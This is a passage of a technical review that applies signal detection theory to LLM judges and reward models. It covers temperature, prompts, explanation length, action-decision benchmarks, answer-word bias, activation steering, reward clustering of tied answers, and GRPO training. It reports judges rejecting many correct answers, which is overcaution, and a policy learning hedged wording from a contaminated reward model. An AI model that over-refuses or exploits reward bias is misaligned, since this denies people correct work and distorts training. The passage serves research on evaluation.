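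Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 trials in all. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the evidence, and measured how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones. He preregistered the prediction that, up to T = 1, the criterion c would change while the area under the ROC curve stayed constant, within an equivalence margin of 0.016 derived from simulations.

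The area instead rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures. Even up to T = 1, it rose by 0.035 to 0.093 on the larger of the two question sets. The criterion also moved, from about −2.88 to −1.40, and accuracy fell. The base version of Llama-3-8B answered 59.2% of the questions in the larger set correctly at T = 0.1 and 33.6% at T = 2.

The comparison with payoffs fails because temperature changes the stimulus. Paying someone differently doesn't change the weights they lift, but a model at a higher temperature gives different answers, and those answers supply the evidence. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at a low temperature, and a random correct answer has a higher log-probability than a random incorrect one 75% of the time. At a higher temperature, 20 of the correct answers become mistakes with lower log-probabilities than any remaining correct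 answer. If the other rankings stay the same, the area under the curve rises from 0.75 to (40 × 0.75 + 20 × 1)/60 = 0.83, even though the model's accuracy has fallen to 40% and its knowledge hasn't improved.

The change in c is also hard to interpret, because the models never had to accept or reject an answer. Cacioli placed cutoffs on the log-probabilities at T = 1 and kept them fixed, so c changed when the log-probabilities moved relative to those cutoffs.

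Scoring mistakes may also have contributed. The automatic scorer marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, added a fourth model and found that the scorer often failed when the right answer was inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. With corrected labels, the log-probabilities of every model except the base version of Llama-3-8B stayed about equally informative about correctness as temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, while accuracy still fell. This follow-up covers a narrower range of temperatures and uses a different measure of discrimination, so it doesn't refute the original rise, but it makes a general effect of temperature on sensitivity less certain.

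#### Temperature in a judge of other texts

These small models were assessing answers they had just generated, whereas a judge's temperature doesn't change the text it reads. A judge that gives its verdict in a single token reports an error with probability σ(m/T), where T is the temperature and m is the score for "flawed" minus the score for "acceptable". This probability is one half at m = 0 whatever the temperature, so raising the temperature leaves the cutoff in place but increases internal noise, which should lower d′.

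For example, suppose m has a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 3 for flawed answers and −1 for sound ones. Near T = 0, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. At T = 1, sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8, which lowers d′ to about 1.5 and moves c to about −0.37. The value of c changes only because its unit, the total spread of the evidence, has grown. The ratio c/d′ stays at −0.25 because the cutoff hasn't moved relative to the two means.

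Experiments with real judges confirm that raising the temperature adds noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score each of 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at T = 0, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The rank correlation between the average score and the answer's true level stayed near 0.88. But averaging five scores removes much of the internal noise, and the answers came from only three widely spaced levels, so single verdicts on subtle differences could still have become less reliable.

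Other studies found little effect of temperature on broader measures. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) tested 32 models at 11 temperatures and found that agreement on individual texts hardly changed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same for two judges' agreement with people. Feng and colleagues tested two Qwen judges and found that order inconsistency also stayed nearly constant. The smaller judge's inconsistency on the hard set was 0.378 or 0.379 at all five temperatures. None of these measures separates d′ from c. Agreement on individual texts, for example, is a correlation, so it would stay the same if a judge became more lenient and raised every score by the same amount.

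*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that balanced accuracy fell for two models when the experimenters turned sampling off, and that a majority vote over three sampled runs did better than one run on average. The benefit of voting fits the noise model, but the drop in accuracy without sampling doesn't. Judges that write out their reasoning may behave differently because temperature also affects the reasoning.

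### Instructions and stated risks

Cacioli used a conservative prompt to ask the two instruction-tuned models to be stricter. The prompt changed the criterion, c, by only 0.01 to 0.11 but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions.

Instruction tuning looked more like a pure criterion shift. At T = 1, the tuned and base versions of Llama-3-8B differed by 0.48 in c but by only 0.055 in d_a, the version of d′ for unequal variances. However, the areas under their ROC curves were 0.773 and 0.836. That difference is four times the margin the study set for temperature, so by this standard their sensitivity was not equivalent.

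Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, moved the criterion much further by describing risks in the prompt. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible responses each. The task closest to error detection was deciding whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence. The prompt either mentioned no risk or warned that giving one of the responses was highly risky. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion c was below −0.6 when one response was risky and above +0.6 when the other was. The other two models usually avoided the risky response too, though some of their shifts were not significant.

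Sensitivity clearly changed in four of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions. These differences in d′ ranged from 13% to 41%, and the largest was GPT-5's on the missing-word task. Servajean and Servajean therefore also compared c/d′, which showed the same pattern of criterion shifts. Another 19 differences in d′ were not significant, and four were significant but too uncertain to count as practically important. With roughly 10,000 trials per condition, a non-significant result rules out large changes, but an equivalence test would show how large any remaining change could be.

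### Explanations attached to the answer

AI systems often present an answer with an account of how they reached it. A judge might trust a detailed account too much and miss errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five LLM judges and 19 tasks. Each task asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The judge saw the options, some customer reviews and a recommendation that was either correct or violated exactly one requirement. When there was a violation, one of the reviews revealed it.

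The recommendation came with no account, a four-step summary, a seven-step account that checked each requirement, or an eight-step account that also included a claim to have verified the violated requirement. Running each combination three times produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table combines results from all five judges in the condition where the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described.

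| Account | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Seven steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Eight steps | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The judges kept catching the errors but rejected more correct answers as the account grew longer. The most affected judge, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, rejected 58% of correct answers without an account and 96% with the longest one. The rate rose much less for two Claude models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

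#### What d′ means at ceiling

The hit rates are too close to 100% to establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the accounts moved the criterion and left sensitivity essentially unchanged. Each row of the table includes about 285 flawed answers, of which the judges missed four without an account and none with the seven-step account. After the correction for perfect scores, this difference of four misses raises z(H) by 0.77, which more than offsets the rise of 0.53 in z(F). If the judges had also missed four errors with the seven-step account, d′ would have been 1.90 instead of 2.66.

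For qwen3-next-80b, the same correction makes sensitivity appear to collapse, with d′ falling from 2.2 without an account to 0.7 with the longest one. The reported values of c imply that the judge caught all 57 errors in both conditions. With no misses, the corrected z(H) depends only on the number of trials, so this fall is no more reliable than the stability in the table. For d′ to have stayed at 2.2 while 96% of correct answers were rejected, the judge could have missed only about one error in 20,000, and 57 trials are too few to measure a miss rate that low.

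The judges' stated reasons are better evidence that they still recognised the errors. When they rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the requirement it violated 98% of the time, and this share hardly varied with the length of the account. A judge that rejected answers indiscriminately could not do this. Measuring d′ would require errors subtle enough that the judges sometimes miss them. Confidence ratings would add little for qwen3-next-80b because its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

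Part of the shift in c comes from the evidence available to the judge, not from greater caution. Without restaurant names on the reviews, about 60% of the stated reasons for false rejections were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When Chen and colleagues added the names, this reason disappeared, and qwen3-next-80b's false rejections with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. The names gave the judge more information, but measured by c, it only became more lenient. Even with the names, longer accounts raised its false rejections from 25% to 65%.

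### Calculating the evidence

An experimenter who can calculate the strength of the evidence can place every model's criterion on the same scale. Dong and colleagues built a test that allows this, called FlipAct, and gave it to 44 open models. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The task resembles judging because the model gives a yes/no verdict on a proposal, but the proposal is an action rather than a written answer.

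The state of the situation is a whole number v, where 0 is normal. A tool moves the state by μ steps in direction δ, which is +1 or −1. The evidence score measures how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|.

The correct answer is "yes" whenever ΔU is above zero. Suppose a room is either very dry (v = −2) or dangerously wet (v = +3), and the available tools are a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three.

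| Tool | Very dry room | Dangerously wet room |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier | +2, yes | −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier | −3, no | +3, yes |

The same tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what the tool does. Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's answers with

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)),

where the slope a represents sensitivity and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, represents the criterion. A positive τ means that the model says yes less often than the rule warrants.

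#### A step instead of a gradual rise

For 21 models, the data determined τ well enough to analyse the shape of their responses. The table gives the median share of "yes" answers at each evidence score.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The rule counts any improvement as sufficient, so ignoring the size of the evidence is not a mistake here. An ideal model's rate would jump from 0% to 100% between 0 and +1. The models' main failing is that they accept only about half of the helpful actions. They also accept tools that overshoot slightly and leave the situation no better. All the questions with a score of 0 involve such tools.

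The size of the evidence may also have been hard to judge from the questions, which indicate it only through words such as "slightly" and the choice of tool. When another language model rated a sample of the tools, it gave exactly the same magnitude in only 67% of cases.

A step function predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve, which was reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models. This is because their predictions differ most at the extremes, and only 132 of the 1,880 questions have a score of +3 or −3. For example, if a model says yes to 15% of harmful actions and 47% of helpful ones, a logistic curve through these two averages predicts 41% at +1 and 65% at +3, while the step function predicts 47% at both.

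The interpretation of τ depends on the choice of curve. This model answers yes only 47% of the time, however strong the evidence is, but its logistic curve crosses 50% at a score of about 1.8. That crossing therefore doesn't mark the score above which the model will probably answer yes. For 9 of the 21 models, the observed rate of yes answers never reached 50%, so their τ comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

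Signal detection theory explains what τ does measure. Let x₀ be the midpoint between the average negative score and the average positive score, and D the distance between them. Plot z(F) at the negative average and z(H) at the positive one. The straight line through these points has slope d′/D and height −c at x₀, so it reaches zero, which corresponds to a 50% rate, at

x = x₀ + D·c/d′.

Dong and colleagues found almost exactly this relationship across the models, with τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 c/d′ and a correlation of 0.999. So τ is the ratio of criterion to sensitivity, rescaled by the spacing of the questions. Its sign and the way it ranks the models are meaningful, but it is not a threshold on the strength of the evidence.

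A judge's psychometric function can mislead in the same way if the fit assumes a lapse rate of zero, so the experimenter should also plot the raw proportions.

### Preferences for an answer word

Of the 21 models, 18 had a positive τ, which could mean that they require strong evidence to act or that they are biased toward answering "no". The reversed questions described earlier, in which "no" means act, separate these explanations. The average of τ under the two wordings is the evidence threshold, τ_d, and half the difference between the two values is the bias toward "no", b.

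| Model | τ, original | τ, reversed | τ_d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Qwen3.5-27B mostly answers "no" to both questions, so it looks reluctant under one wording and eager under the other. Its τ_d is close to zero, but its numbers are only rough because two of its fitted values lie outside the range of scores tested. Microsoft's phi-4 is reluctant under both wordings, and a slight preference for "yes" hides part of this reluctance. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, which returns a probability and so can't favor one answer word over another. Its τ was +1.35, and the same calculation gave a b of −0.20 ± 0.24, which is close to zero.

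A single reversal still combines several effects. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a "yes" can reflect the word itself, its position in the list of options, or a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang put moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials. To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang asked in some prompts whether the model approved of an action and in others whether it opposed the action, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position.

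Replacing "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, and varying which label means which answer, separates a preference for affirming from the effect of the word "yes". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the ordinary reversal test (−0.08) but a strong preference for affirming when the labels were neutral (+0.42). In the yes/no format, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this preference. An experimenter who wants to measure a judge's criterion should therefore both reverse the question and use neutral labels. Huang's other solution is to let the model state its decision in free text and have a second model classify it. Classifying models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the texts that both scored.

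### Model updates, reasoning and steering

Model updates can move the criterion a long way. On FlipAct, τ was +2.18 for the January 2025 release of Mistral-Small-24B and −1.10 for the June release, although both have the same number of parameters. Letting models reason before answering significantly increased the slope in four models with at most 4 billion parameters. In larger models, reasoning mostly moved τ towards acting; for Qwen3.5-27B, τ fell from +2.67 to +1.57.

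Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a model's own yes/no answers from its activations, and used the classifier's weights as the direction of the vector. They tested the steered models on 600 examples from the benchmark When2Call, chosen so that half needed a tool. In all five main models, the criterion c moved towards acting. Mistral-Small-24B had the largest shift, from +0.39 to −0.13, and called a tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points.

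This experiment couldn't have detected a large loss of sensitivity, because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. A strength that lowered d′ from 2 to 1.5 would still have qualified. The direction also had limited specificity. Steering moved 11 of the 16 models tested significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the further checks, which included comparisons with random vectors of the same length.

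In a second experiment, four models learned to imitate their own steered copies, so that the shift became part of their weights. The table gives their results on questions not used in training. The last column gives the result of an equivalence test on the slope with a margin of ±0.12.

| Model | τ before | τ after | Slope before | Slope after | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | Undecided |
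| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | Yes |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | Undecided |

None of the changes in slope is statistically significant, but Mistral-Small-24B's slope fell by 29%, and the equivalence test is correctly inconclusive for that model. The equivalence margin of 0.12 is also wide for gemma-3-12b, since it is a third of that model's original slope.

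Five other benchmarks gave stronger evidence. On these, Dong and colleagues used the log-probabilities of the answers to calculate the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on where the criterion lies. For all four models on all five benchmarks, the change in area was equivalent to zero within ±0.02. If d′ is around 1, this margin corresponds to a change of about 0.09 in d′.

Estimating sensitivity from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates would have been misleading. On QuestBench, one of these benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's d′ appeared to rise by 0.72 after training, while the area under the curve fell by 0.012. The two evidence distributions had unequal spreads, so moving the criterion changed d′ even though the model ranked the examples almost as before.

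Training the same four models on the correct answers, rather than on their steered copies' answers, raised their slopes by 0.48 to 1.19 and also brought τ close to zero. Their accuracy on new FlipAct questions rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, compared with one to five points after imitating the steered copies. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over consistently to other benchmarks.

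## How should a judge treat answers that are equally good?

A scalar reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score, so it ranks them even when nothing important separates them. Malik and colleagues found the opposite problem in LLM judges that rate answers from 1 to 10, which often gave several candidates the same rating. To handle ties well, a judge needs a rule for deciding which differences matter.

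### Indifference below a threshold

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) objected to the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. In his example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* traces the problem to the just noticeable difference, which is almost always greater than zero.

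In its simplest numerical form, a semiorder gives each option a value u and sets one threshold δ. The person prefers option a to option b if u(a) > u(b) + δ, and is indifferent if the two values differ by δ or less.

For example, suppose three office notices have values of 5.0, 5.6 and 6.2, and the threshold is 1. The first two count as equal, and so do the last two, but the third is better than the first. No sorting into classes can reproduce this pattern. Putting the first and third notices in different classes breaks at least one of the middle notice's ties, while putting all three in one class hides the meaningful difference between the first and third.

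Treating reward scores within some tolerance of each other as tied creates a semiorder, in which answer A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. Sorting the scores into classes makes ties transitive but separates some answers with nearly equal scores.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues chose classes. They assume that each prompt has a limited number of quality levels and that all answers on a level are equally good. They then replace accuracy with two measures, where r is the reward, u is the quality level and ε is the tolerance:

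- Discriminative ability, D(ε), is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when u(a) > u(b).
- Specificity is the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by no more than ε when u(a) = u(b).

Ordinary accuracy sets the tie threshold ε to 0 and takes a weighted average of accuracy on pairs with a better answer and accuracy on equally good pairs. If 30% of pairs are equally good and the model never declares a tie, its accuracy can't exceed 70%. Most benchmarks leave out equally good pairs, so their scores don't measure whether a model can recognize ties.

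The paper's example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six correct answers and two wrong ones. The table shows the scores that two reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, gave to seven of the eight answers. It leaves out one correct answer, Simona Halep, the women's singles champion.

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
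| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scored Strýcová and Hsieh 6.5 points apart, although they won the women's doubles together. A language model trained on these scores would gain 2.6 points by changing its answer from Hingis, which is wrong, to Farah, which is correct. It would gain another 18 points by changing from Farah to Djokovic, although both are correct.

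The eight answers form 12 pairs of unequal quality and 16 of equal quality. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM ranks 7 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly (58%) and ties 3 of the 16 equal pairs (19%). With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 ranks 10 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly (83%). The paper gives Skywork V1's specificity, the share of equal pairs it ties, as 25%, but the scores allow at most 3 ties in the 16 pairs, or 19%.

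The correct answers may not be equally good. Someone who asks for "a winner at Wimbledon" may well expect a singles champion, and if so, some of the preference for Djokovic is justified.

### Why no tolerance is perfect

Viswanathan and colleagues show that a reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still have poor specificity. Suppose neighbouring quality levels are one unit apart in reward, and each answer's score deviates from its level by a random amount η, uniformly distributed between −½ and +½. Scores from different levels never overlap, so the ranking is always right.

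The difference between two deviations, η_a − η_b, has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1 with its peak at 0. If a is one level better than b, their scores differ by 1 + η_a − η_b. This falls short of ε when η_a − η_b is below ε − 1, which is a corner of the triangle with an area of ε²/2. Therefore

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2.

If the two answers are equally good, their scores differ only by η_a − η_b. The judge wrongly separates them when this lies in either of two corners, each with an area of (1 − ε)²/2, so

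specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its derivative, 1 − (3/2)ε, is zero at ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6.

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Sorting scores into classes works better than using a tolerance, which treats two answers as equal when their scores are close enough. With two levels centred on 0 and 1, a boundary at 0.5 puts every answer in the right class, so both measures reach 100%. Scores of −0.4 and 0.4 both belong to the lower level, while scores of 0.4 and 0.6 belong to different levels. A tolerance can't get both pairs right, because the equal pair is further apart than the unequal one.

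#### Is that better sensitivity?

In signal detection terms, a "yes" is a report that two answers differ in quality. Discriminative ability is then the hit rate, except that the judge must also pick the better answer, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Raising ε lowers both rates. This shifts the criterion along one ROC curve but doesn't change the evidence, which is the difference between the two scores. Grouping also uses where each score lies relative to the class boundary.

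A fair test compares the two rules at the same false-alarm rate. The paper's appendix replaces the uniform deviations with normal ones. Its ratio ρ is the distance between levels divided by the standard deviation within a level, which is the d′ of a single answer. The following figures use the appendix's formulas with ρ = 2 and two equally common levels.

| Rule | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|
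| Tolerance of 0.785 | 27% | 62% |
| Grouping, boundary midway between the levels | 27% | 71% |
| Grouping, boundary one standard deviation too high | 27% | 49% |

Grouping with the right boundary detects more real differences without more false alarms, which a shift in the criterion alone could not do. But the reward model itself is no more sensitive, because d′ for a single answer is 2 in every row. The improvement comes from knowing where the boundary is, and a misplaced boundary makes performance worse. Grouping also discards information about rank. The raw scores order 92% of unequal pairs correctly, while the best grouping orders 71% correctly, ties 27% and reverses 3%.

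### Grouping scores with dropout

In practice nobody knows where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from a batch of answers to the same prompt. Their algorithm, reward clustering, needs no further training:

1. Score each answer with the reward model.
2. Score each answer four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units. The standard deviation of these scores, σ_i, represents the model's uncertainty about answer i.
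3. For each pair, treat the two rewards as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they lie within a distance Δ of each other.
4. Merge answers into groups, starting with the closest, as long as every pair within a group has a probability above a cutoff p*.
5. Rank the groups by their mean score and use the rank as the reward for every answer in the group.

Suppose every σ_i for the seven Wimbledon answers in the table is 2. With the paper's settings for Skywork V1, Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, two answers can share a group if their scores differ by less than about 7.6. The algorithm then forms one group of Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh and another of the remaining four. The reward no longer favours Djokovic over Hsieh, but Cabal and Farah now get the same reward as the two wrong answers. Luce's problem also appears in these scores, because Hsieh is close enough to share a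 group with either Strýcová or Cabal, but Strýcová and Cabal, at 13.7 points apart, are too far apart to share a group with each other.

Dropout measures how much a score changes when the network is disturbed, not item noise. If a reward model consistently favours famous players, that preference can appear in every dropout run and leave σ_i small. Only a large Δ can then cover the resulting score gap. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, and found that the number of dropout runs, from 3 to 12, made almost no difference.

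### Results on the Ties subset

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 contains 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and counts for one sixth of the benchmark's overall score. To pass, a model must score every correct answer higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the worst correct answer and the best wrong one must exceed the spread among the correct answers. If the seven colours score between 4 and 6 and the best wrong answer scores 1, the gap of 3 exceeds the spread of 2, so the model passes even though it scores some colours higher than others.

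Malik and colleagues included the second part so that reinforcement learning would reward correctness more than it penalised variety among correct answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall score on the benchmark, scored 81.2 on Ties, while an LLM judge in third place scored 90.6.

Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own measures to this subset, with a tolerance equal to 10% of each prompt's score spread. The table gives percentages before and after clustering.

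| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Official Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

After clustering, the average rose and the official score fell for all four models. A model fails the first part of the official rule on a prompt if even one correct answer is grouped with a wrong one. GRM met that part on 83% of prompts before clustering and 35% afterwards.

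These figures allow a rough version of the test at equal false-alarm rates. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the 10% tolerance because in most cases it gave the raw scores their best average of specificity and discriminative ability. If that holds for Skywork V1, a wider tolerance with a specificity of 52.5% would have a discriminative ability of at most 89.1%, compared with 97.4% for clustering. But the size of this gain is uncertain, because an appendix lists clustering's average as only 70.9 for the same model and number of dropout runs, barely above the raw scores' 70.8.

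Splitting the answers at their median score, a crude boundary, worked worse than using no boundary. It gave averages between 62.2 and 64.0, below the raw scores for every model.

### What happens in reinforcement learning

Small score differences can have large effects in training because of how common algorithms scale them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

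A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

If four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 10. A group of equally good answers can therefore change the language model as much as a group that contains serious errors.

Random noise in the reward would do less damage than a consistent bias. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that independent noise with a mean of zero leaves the gradient of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, correct on average. But if a reward model consistently favours a certain phrase, the language model can learn to use that phrase.

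Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this with reward models they deliberately contaminated. Most of the training pairs favoured answers that followed an instruction, but 10% or 20% favoured hedged wording over confident wording in equally correct answers. With 20% contamination, the language model trained on raw scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. Asked a riddle, it answered "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". The model trained on clustered rewards settled on a plain answer and kept its performance on the main task. Clipping extreme scores worked well at 10% contamination but failed badly at 20%.

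They then used four ordinary reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, with eight answers each. They tested two strengths of the KL penalty, which limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, and ran each combination three times. Across three benchmarks, clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, with no significant losses in the other 14. The table gives the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2 before GRPO training.

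| Reward model | Low penalty: raw | Low penalty: clustered | High penalty: raw | High penalty: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helps most with ArmoRM, where training on the raw scores severely damaged the model. Even with clustering, the model ended below its starting point. With the two Skywork models, the effect is small or negative. The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 comes from one failed run, in which the model answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The fall would count as significant if that run hadn't also made the standard deviation so large. Three runs per condition are too few to rule out moderate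 harm, so the results support clustering mainly as protection against a poor reward model.

### The case for keeping small differences

Earlier work appears to reach the opposite conclusion. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. If V is the average variance of those scores, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Cutting V to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound.

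The paper's main experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used ArmoRM to define true quality. One reward model ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of the language model's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across a handful of reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch (a pass through the training prompts) correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

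Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance between quality levels helps, but variance within a level teaches irrelevant preferences. Another experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* fits this view. The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

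The main experiment couldn't separate the two kinds of variance because it treated every ArmoRM preference as true quality. On the Ties subset, ArmoRM had the lowest specificity of the four models, at 35%. A language model that learned ArmoRM's preference for one correct answer over another would have appeared to improve.

The squeezed scores would also matter less under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The important factor there is how the answers split. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's gradient is largest when half the answers in a group are right. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are undefined and standard implementations set them to zero, so the group provides no reward signal. If each answer has a 90% chance of passing, all the rewards are equal in 43% of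 groups of eight.

Giving all eight answers the same reward does no harm when they are equally good. But suppose each answer is an office notice, and some are missing one item while others are missing three. A pass/fail reward would fail them all, whereas a count of the missing items would favor the nearly complete ones.

Such partial credit can help when the judge is an LLM. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts on each requirement with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties, and the language models trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. They scored higher in 7 of the 8 comparisons that used the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, but in only 3 of the 8 that used a judge with 3 billion parameters. The stronger judge's ratings led to better models even though they agreed less often than its true/false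 verdicts with the reference verdicts on whether a requirement was met. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern suggests that finer rewards help when the judge can tell degrees of quality apart.

### Choosing between a fine and a coarse reward

Whether a judge should give fine scores or group similar answers under one score depends partly on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, fine scores are safer. An arbitrary preference among the best answers is harmless because any of them will do, but grouping a correct answer with a wrong one can lead to the wrong choice. In reinforcement learning, the case for grouping is stronger because the same arbitrary preference affects every update.

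How a judge should treat equally good answers also depends on how well it can place a boundary between good and bad ones. For a pass/fail reward, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the average GRPO advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J/σ. Here J is Youden's J, the pass rate for good answers minus the pass rate for bad ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that half the answers are good and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. J is then 0.6 and the difference in advantage is 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. At J = 0 the language model learns nothing about quality, and below zero it learns to produce bad answers.

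A developer can also keep the fine scores and reduce the weight of unreliable ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates the noise in each score and subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group. What remains, the signal variance, replaces the total variance in the GRPO formula, and each advantage is multiplied by

signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance of that score).

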